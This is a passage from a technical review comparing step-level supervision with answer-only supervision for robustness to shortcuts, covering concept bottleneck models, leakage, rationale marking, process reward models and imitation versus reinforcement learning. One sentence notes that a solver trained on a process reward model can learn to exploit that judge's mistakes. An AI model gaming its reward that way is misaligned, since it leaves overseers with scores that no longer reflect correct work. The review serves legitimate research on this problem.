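| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The network without attribute labels had the same layers as the others, including one with 112 units, so its 13 to 15 extra points of error are probably due to the missing labels. On the original photos it made the fewest errors of the four. Attribute labels lowered accuracy somewhat on familiar data and raised it when the cue no longer predicted the right answer, which is what we would expect if they reduce reliance on a shortcut.

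According to Koh and colleagues, the gain arises because many species share each attribute. If 40 of the 200 species have black wings, for example, then black wings appear in 40 kinds of place in the training photos. To predict black wings from the background, a network would have to learn all 40, while a single rule about wings covers every case.

The labels make the shortcut harder to learn, but they do not rule it out. In the training data, each background appeared with only one species, and all birds of a species had the same attribute labels, so the background still determined every attribute. This may be why the share of wrong attributes doubled when the backgrounds changed, and why the models still misidentified about half of the birds.

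It is also unclear whether the labels would have helped without the bottleneck. The researchers trained another network that predicted the species directly, with the attributes as extra outputs. It had the lowest error on the original photos, 16.2%, but they did not test it on changed backgrounds.

### When the attribute depends on the background

Attribute labels can't remove a cue that predicts the attribute as well as it predicts the class. One example is location in a training set with four species, each always photographed in its own place.

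| Species | Background | Black wings | Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormorant | Lake | Yes | Yes |
| Swan | Lake | No | Yes |
| Crow | Field | Yes | No |
| White dove | Field | No | No |

Half of the birds on lakes have black wings, and so do half of those in fields, so the network has to detect wing colour from the bird rather than the background. But every bird on a lake has webbed feet and no bird in a field does. A network that predicts webbed feet whenever it detects water therefore gets every attribute and every species right. Given a cormorant in a field, it will predict black wings and no webbed feet, and classify the bird as a crow.

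*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with handwritten digits. All odd digits were green in training, and all even digits were green in the test. The models predicted each digit and its colour, then used these predictions to decide whether the digit was odd or even. In training, colour was enough to give the final answer, though not to identify the digit. Every model failed the test, including the one that the paper proposes.

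Unlike the other models, the proposed model does not use colour in its final step, because a language model reviewed the links between concepts and deleted the one from colour to odd or even. When the researchers replaced the predicted digits with the true ones at test time, this model's accuracy rose to about 90%, a larger improvement than any other model made. Removing the link had not stopped the network from predicting the wrong digits.

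People can also delete unwanted concepts by hand. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to do this for two models trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Neither model used human-labelled concepts. One scored each photo against a list of phrases such as "beach", and the other found recurring image patches. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

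| Treatment | Phrases as concepts | Image patches as concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Background concepts deleted | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Deleted, then retrained on the same photos | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Deleted, then retrained with reweighted photos | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Deleted, then retrained with reweighted and altered photos | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deleting concepts had little effect on one model and hurt the other. When retrained on the same photos, the phrase-based model replaced the deleted concepts with "water" and "bamboo". Most of the improvement came from changing the data. The researchers used the deleted concepts to estimate each photo's background, then gave more weight to photos in which bird and background did not match. They also mixed unwanted backgrounds into photos that followed the usual pattern. The phrase-based model's results after reweighting varied by about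 15 points between sessions, so the ranking of these two treatments is uncertain.

### Leakage

A bottleneck can also let a cue through when the predicted concepts look correct. Suppose a network reports the probability of a bone spur as 0.90 for patients with mild arthritis and 0.99 for patients with severe arthritis. Both values mean that the patient has a spur, but the second part of the network can read the severity from the difference. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, written $I$. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the network's representation of it and $Y$ the class, there is leakage about the class when

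$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

A representation can also leak information about another concept $C_j$, in which case $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage in models that grade knee arthritis by giving each model only one concept. Models given the true value of their concept had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept from the X-ray, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Their predicted concept must therefore have carried much other information about the grade. Models trained sequentially or independently had errors much closer to those of models given the true concept.

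Joint training allows the most leakage, yet it did as well as independent training in the test with changed backgrounds. On the original photos, it had led by about four points. This fits the idea that the lead came from leaked information that stopped being useful when the backgrounds changed. It also suggests that most errors in the changed-background test came from misread attributes, since the second part of the independently trained model had never learned to use leaked information.

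Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict that a person is male. A simple remedy is to round each concept prediction to yes or no, but 112 such values can still identify a species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained simple classifiers to recover the species from the predicted attributes of models trained on the same bird photos. Rounding reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than one point when every bird of a species had the same labels, and by 5 to 13 points when the labels described each photo separately.

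Swapping parts between models can show whether their concepts mean the same thing. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, connected the concept detector of one model to the classifier of another. With full concept labels on the bird photos, accuracy fell by less than one point. On an artificial task, they reduced the weight of the concept labels in the loss. The original models remained nearly perfect, but accuracy fell to chance after the swap, so each model had learned its own encoding of the concepts. Two detectors trained on the same photos can both learn to infer webbed feet from water, so a successful swap doesn't show that the concepts are free of spurious cues.

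Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A list is complete if the image $X$ adds almost no information about the class $Y$ once the concepts $C$ are known, or $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. If nobody labelled scales, a model restricted to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. He proposes training models to give the right answer when a person supplies all the true concepts, while still letting them use other information. He also regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks that researchers should not confuse with leakage.

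This is a reasonable defence of leakage, but it makes concept labels a weaker safeguard against shortcuts. The additional information could be a real feature of the bird that nobody labelled, or it could be the background, and measures of leakage do not distinguish the two. Measured leakage can also be low because a model bypasses its concepts, as with one of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which had almost no leakage because it predicted the class from the image instead.

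Less leakage doesn't necessarily make a model more robust either. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which concepts a model uses. The researchers added irrelevant concepts that contained leaked information. With about ten concepts per decision on Waterbirds, the added concepts made up 86% of those selected by a linear method, 34% for a nonlinear method and 6% for the paper's own nonlinear method. Without the added concepts, the three methods reached 67.8%, 71.9% and 70.4% accuracy on test photos in which bird and background often did not match, so the method that best avoided leaked concepts was not the most accurate.

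### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

A detector respects locality if it predicts a concept from the part of the image where the concept appears. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction. They found that predictions of wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and predictions of leg colour did not depend on the legs. They caution that saliency maps may not suit these models.

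*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by covering parts of the image. Its artificial images contained triangles and squares placed independently, so one shape revealed nothing about another. On a scale from 0 to 1, covering the relevant shape changed a standard model's prediction by 0.50 on average, and covering another shape changed it by 0.05. On bird photos, where the head and body reveal a lot about the tail, the two figures were 0.113 and 0.107, so covering a bird's tail affected the prediction of tail colour hardly more than covering another part.

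Training on more combinations of concepts reduced the problem, which the researchers measured as the largest difference between a model's predictions of a concept for two images with the same value of that concept. Weight decay and adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, helped much less. Neither made models resistant to deliberate changes elsewhere in the image without lowering accuracy. Even models trained on the independent shapes remained vulnerable to such changes, so independent concepts do not guarantee locality.

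The labels partly explain the results on birds. To reduce mistakes by individual annotators, Koh and colleagues labelled every photo of a species with the attributes that most of its photos showed. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photos only 82% of the time. For instance, a photo may be labelled with red legs when it shows only the bird's head. Yet models trained on these labels predict about 95% of them correctly, which they can hardly do without inferring attributes from the species. High accuracy on such labels therefore suggests that a model relies on cues other than the visible attributes.

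To limit those cues, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that predicts each attribute from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. A simple classifier using only these predicted attributes identified 43% of species, compared with 72% for a model that could use the whole image. Attribute accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. The best classifier given the annotators' own attributes for each photo identified 37.5% of species. Those annotations are noisy, so a model could exceed this figure by detecting real details that the annotators missed.

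The restricted model still used the wrong parts of the image for many attributes. When every bird of a species had the same labels, the model found the right area for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because it often used the head to predict the rest of the bird. Labelling each photo separately raised the body figure to 46% but lowered the head figure to 59%. Even with these labels, the model found the right area for only 8% of tail attributes and 4% of leg attributes. Restricting a model to small patches also can't by itself stop it from using the background, since a small patch of water predicts webbed feet as well as a large one does.

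Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Blurring the relevant body part lowered its concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered them by about half as much. Yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so anyone who inspected only the concept scores would have missed most of the effect on the prediction.

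### Marking the evidence in text

In text, a network may learn to rely on a famous director's name if most reviews that mention the director are positive. To discourage this, people can mark the words that justify an answer, such as "not worth seeing" in "the famous director's new film is not worth seeing". Explanation regularisation then adds a loss that penalises the network for giving importance to other words.

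*ER-Test* (2022) evaluates this method on two tasks and six datasets. Its out-of-distribution tests used datasets the models had not trained on, sets of closely related examples with different answers, and examples designed to test particular abilities. The marks had little effect on familiar data but in some cases greatly improved out-of-distribution results, even when only some training examples had marks. If the marks mainly discourage shortcuts, one would expect them to have little effect on familiar data.

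Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, replaced human marks with simulated reading times from EZ-Reader, a model of eye movements. If $a_i$ is the share of attention that the network gives to word $i$ of $N$ and $h_i$ is the share that a reader would give it, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - h_i)^2.$$

They also used the reading times to identify likely shortcut words, which predict the answer and get much more attention from the network than from readers. They trained one network, then trained a second to match its predictions. For examples with many shortcut words, they made the first network's predictions less confident before the second learned from them.

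The table shows the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking a claim against evidence, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. In the tests marked "cue broken", shared words no longer indicate that one sentence follows from the other or that two questions match, and words such as "not" no longer indicate that a claim is false.

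| Test | Ordinary training | Full method | Full method without the attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar | 84.2% | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Inference, cue broken | 61.5% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Fact checking, familiar | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| Fact checking, cue broken (version 1) | 55.3% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| Fact checking, cue broken (version 2) | 63.1% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Different questions, familiar | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
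| Different questions with shared words, cue broken | 23.2% | 52.7% | 46.4% |

The full method improved accuracy on every test with a broken cue and hardly changed it on familiar data. But the attention loss, the part that resembles step supervision, contributed little outside the paraphrase task. It added 1.2 points of the 8.6-point gain in inference and 0.2 to 0.5 points in fact checking, differences that could be due to chance. Adjusting confidence mattered more. Without it, accuracy on the inference test was 64.2%. Simulated reading times seem to have helped mainly by identifying which words the model should rely on less.

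Reading time is also an imperfect substitute for human marks, because people may spend longer on rare or long words, whether or not they matter to the answer. Even careful marks can point to a spurious cue. Anyone checking the claim "she did not win the prize" would mark "not", since it reverses the meaning. If most training claims containing "not" are false, the mark directs the network to the word it uses as a shortcut.

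### What the labels need, and how rendered images can provide it

Labels are most likely to remove a cue when they contain enough information on their own to find the answer, are correct for the individual image or sentence rather than just its class, and vary independently of the cue. The first condition doesn't always require labelling everything, since one labelled digit was enough in the digit-addition example. Wing colour met the third condition among the four birds, but webbed feet did not.

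These conditions are easier to meet when a program draws the training images, because it can label every concept correctly and combine concepts and backgrounds freely. Li and colleagues trained a vision network entirely on such images and tested it on real photographs. The network had to locate an object's parts, such as the corners of a car, in two and three dimensions. They supervised an early layer with labels for the object's orientation, and later layers with labels for the visibility and position of its parts.

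On photographs, this network did better than one trained only on the final task and, in some cases, better than earlier methods trained on real images. It also did better than a network that had to predict all the same concepts at its last layer. Both networks had the same labels, so this advantage must have come from where in the network the labels were applied. Renderings differ from photographs in texture, lighting and much else, so the result shows that the network generalised better but not which cue, if any, the labels removed.

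## Does rewarding steps generalise better than rewarding answers?

When a network is trained with step rewards, it writes its own steps, a person, a program or a process reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring steps more likely. Hints, worked solutions and labelled concepts instead give the network the correct intermediate results. With step rewards, the network can discover a method that nobody demonstrated, but it can learn only from steps that it already writes some of the time.

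Rewards for answers give coarser feedback. A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem and compares the reward $r_i$ of each with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of four solutions reach the right answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the values of $A$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Every token in a solution gets that solution's value. Training therefore encourages a wrong step that happened to precede a right answer, and discourages a correct step in a solution that later went wrong.

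Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates when this becomes a serious problem. In his model, what the final result reveals about a step shrinks by a factor $\eta$ with every later step. With $n$ examples, and with $\Delta^2$ measuring how strongly the quality of a step shows in the result, a learner can judge steps up to about

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

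steps before the end. With 10,000 examples and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, that is 47 steps if $\eta = 0.85$ and 72 if $\eta = 0.9$. Sampling more solutions from the same starting point helps little. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

The result depends on its assumptions. Emadi cites a proof by Jia and colleagues that in standard settings, where the training data cover the possible situations well enough, learning from answers needs at most polynomially more examples than learning from steps. Both results are about how much data a learner needs, so they don't show whether it will avoid shortcuts on unfamiliar problems.

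### Fewer wrong steps behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding answers with imitating written solutions on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. To reward answers, they started with five worked examples in the prompt and had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it on the solutions with the right answer and repeated the cycle.

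The table shows error rates when the researchers chose from 96 solutions to each test problem. "Wrong steps" is the share of right answers that followed at least one wrong step. The last column covers 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems that the models had not trained on.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Wrong steps | Wrong answers, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
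| Answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 65.7% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 67.6% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 63.3% |
| Imitation | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% | 65.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 67.7% |

Imitation and answer rewards led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but imitation led to fewer wrong steps in solutions with right answers. The size of that difference is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The rates were 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for answer rewards when counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, and 18.0% and 31.7% when counting mistakes that either marked. On the unfamiliar problems, step supervision had no visible advantage.

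Uesato and colleagues also used step rewards to train the solver. At each step, the solver wrote 96 candidates and continued from the one that the process reward model scored highest. They then trained the solver on the resulting solutions. When the process reward model also chose the final solution, 12.9% of answers were wrong and 3.8% of right answers followed a wrong step. When they instead used a reward model trained only on answers, both to guide training and to choose the final solution, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%.

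The two reward models may have been too alike for a difference to appear. The process reward model was the answer-trained one with further training on just 1,560 labelled solutions. Before that training, the model's scores for individual steps already matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

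### Choosing among solutions to new exams

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for rewarding steps. Its process reward model was trained on about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems. Choosing from 1,860 solutions to each test problem, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting.

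They also tested the reward models on American school exams and mathematics contests that were too recent to be in the language model's original training text. This time, each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Reward model trained on answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
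| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Across the exams, the process reward model led the answer-trained model by 9.1 points, compared with 5.8 on MATH. On the three AP exams, the answer-trained model did worse than a simple majority vote. The samples are small, since one calculus question is worth 2.2 points, but the process reward model came first on every exam.

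This shows that a judge trained on steps can transfer to new subjects. It doesn't show that step rewards make a solver more robust, because the same language model wrote the solutions in every condition and was never trained on the step scores. The two judges were also trained on different sets of solutions. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained judges on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers, and the judges trained on step labels still chose better solutions.

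### Judging steps on harder problems

ProcessBench, a later benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that all the steps are correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites their finding that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

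*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores. They run from 0 to 100 and combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The problems get harder from left to right.

| Judge | Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
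| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 |

The two 7-billion-parameter judges score similarly on GSM8K but differ by 37 points on the hardest set. Researchers label a step from sampled continuations by having a model finish the solution many times from that point and checking how often it reaches the right answer. A model can recover from a wrong step, so these labels measure whether success is still possible, not whether the step is correct. The score of the judge trained on human labels fell by 24 points, but much of that decline may reflect the difficulty of the problems, since GPT-5.4-Instruct, which had no special training as a judge, also fell by about 21 points.

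Unfamiliar inputs can cause trouble at any level of difficulty. Yang and colleagues' process reward model, for example, did little to help a solver that had never trained on irrelevant sentences. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a process reward model is itself trained, so a solver can learn to exploit its mistakes. Where fixed rules exist, a program can avoid this problem by checking steps against them.

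### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Researchers also disagree about whether models generalise better when they imitate solutions or when they learn from rewards for answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, directions such as "north" were replaced with ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the rules.

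The table shows accuracy under the new rules. For navigation, it counts individual moves.

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Imitation lost far more than reinforcement learning gained, particularly in navigation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* argues that many such comparisons measure whether training damages existing abilities rather than whether it produces new ones, and mix differences in method with differences in data and model strength. Another difference in Chu and colleagues' set-up was that the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker during reinforcement learning. It also needed some imitation training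 beforehand to learn the output format.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and traced it to a shortcut. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one test, they prompted the model to write its moves as numbers but gave credit only for the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Models trained by imitation did about as well on this test as on familiar problems. They could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instruction, because the instructions had never changed during training.

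Lin and colleagues then replaced the four words with random words in each training example and stated the random words' meanings in the prompt. Accuracy with new instructions rose sharply, and the models stopped using the old words. This more varied data removed the shortcut without any step labels.

Written steps helped with a different problem. Models trained on answers alone did badly on Sokoban puzzles with larger grids or extra boxes, and on card problems with higher card values or five-card hands. Training on written reasoning greatly improved these results, and combining it with varied instructions matched or beat reinforcement learning. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, so the models imitating it may have inherited some of what it learned from rewards. The varied instructions also gave them evidence that Chu and colleagues'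 models, trained on a single rule, never had.

Other replies also focus on the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples for models that process images and text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that reinforcement learning usually uses many more solutions than imitation does. In their experiments with Qwen models, imitation generalised much better when it had as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning. It generalised as well as reinforcement learning when the total number of sampled solutions was the same, and better when those solutions also came from a careful mixture of sources.

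This dispute provides little evidence about step supervision. Lin and colleagues took their answer-only training set for the card game from Chu and colleagues, so the imitation that failed on that game did not teach intermediate reasoning. The reinforcement learning that succeeded rewarded only outcomes.

### Learning to judge steps from answers alone

Fan and colleagues' main experiment goes further than the agreement Uesato and colleagues had noticed. In TIPS, the method Fan and colleagues used, a language model reads a finished solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and then judges the final answer. The reward depends only on that last judgement. Even so, training on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, and its score on OmniMath, the hardest set, from 59.4 to 80.0.

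Their explanation is that checking the steps helps a model judge the answer, so reasoning that finds real mistakes earns more reward. They express this as a bound:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning $Z$ adds about the true step labels $Y$, given $R$, the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason. On the right, $D$ is whether the answer is right, and $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about $D$ given $R$. The term $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to an error rate of $P_e$ when the model judges answers, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about $D$ that remains once the step labels are also known.

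Suppose half of the answers are right, the model cannot tell which before reasoning, and the step labels fully determine whether an answer is right. If the model judges 90% of answers correctly after reasoning, the reasoning must contain at least $1 - 0.47 - 0 = 0.53$ bits of information about the steps. If a superficial cue allowed 90% accuracy before reasoning, the bound would fall to zero.

The bound doesn't explain how the model learns to locate a mistake. Reasoning that consisted only of "there is an error somewhere" would satisfy it. The evidence for locating mistakes comes from the experiments, which also show when the method fails:

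- **The model must reason in writing.** When Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave its labels without reasoning first, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.
- **It must already be fairly good at checking steps.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging answers, but its judgement of steps soon peaked and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect a shortcut. A version of the same model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did not decline.
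- **The steps must largely determine the outcome.** On tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. Such tasks can fail because an action is missing, even if no single step is wrong.

Getting better at judging steps also depends on being rewarded for judging. When Fan and colleagues rewarded the same Instruct model for correct answers to problems, its score for judging steps fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Learning to judge steps did little to improve problem solving. The Thinking model's accuracy on two recent competitions rose by 0.8 and 1.6 points, while the Instruct model's stayed the same on one and fell by 4.6 points on the other.

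Even the choice of solutions improved little. When the Thinking model chose among eight solutions written by another model, its average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.3%, although its score for finding mistakes had risen by 25 points. Majority voting reached 67.8%, and picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have reached 78.1%.

### Arithmetic under altered rules

Chen and colleagues' counterfactual mathematics test comes closest to measuring whether rewarding steps makes a solver more robust. When the rules were altered, for example so that addition came before multiplication, models supervised on outcomes lost far more accuracy than models supervised on steps. Chen and colleagues present this as a comparison between rewarding answers and rewarding steps.

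But the paper doesn't describe the reward procedure or the source of the step labels. The process reward model could have been used to train the solver or to choose among finished solutions, as in Lightman and colleagues' study, and each use would support a different conclusion. The reported averages cover five runs, which vary by only about 0.3 points, or one or two of the 472 problems. That suggests the runs were repeated tests of one trained model rather than five separate trainings, so the variation gives little evidence about whether the result would hold after retraining.

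Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models represented the altered rules internally. They wrote problems in which a familiar symbol had a new meaning, such as "+" for multiplication, and fitted linear probes to the hidden states. In the outcome-supervised model, probes could identify the symbol from the first layer but could hardly identify the operation at any layer. In the process-supervised model, probes could identify the operation in layers 16 to 24. This result fits their account, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show that the model used the information.

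### Supervised features and features left out

A study of human behaviour provides a further test of whether supervising a process transfers. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, trained language models to behave like people in three psychological tasks. In one, players repeatedly choose from four decks of cards with different risks. Some models learned only to predict each human choice. For others, the researchers added a loss on features of the whole run:

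$$L = L_{\text{choice}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

Here $f_k$ is the model's value for feature $k$ (such as how often it returns to the same deck), $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the human mean and standard deviation for that feature, and $w_k$ is its weight. A classifier then predicted whether each run came from a person. The table shows how often it classified the models' runs as human, averaged over five model sizes.

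| Features used by the classifier | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and features |
|---|---|---|
| Those supervised in training | 42% | 66% |
| Others from the same task | 34% | 39% |
| Those of a different task | 17% | 20% |

Supervising the features improved results by 24 points on those features, 5 on others from the same task and 3 on a different task. Models trained only on choices also transferred poorly to new tasks, so the weakness was not specific to process supervision. The loss rewarded resemblance to people rather than correct steps, and it applied to averages over a run, which many different procedures can produce. Requiring a correct running total constrains a model more tightly, but any step reward may score a property that no longer matters when the task changes.
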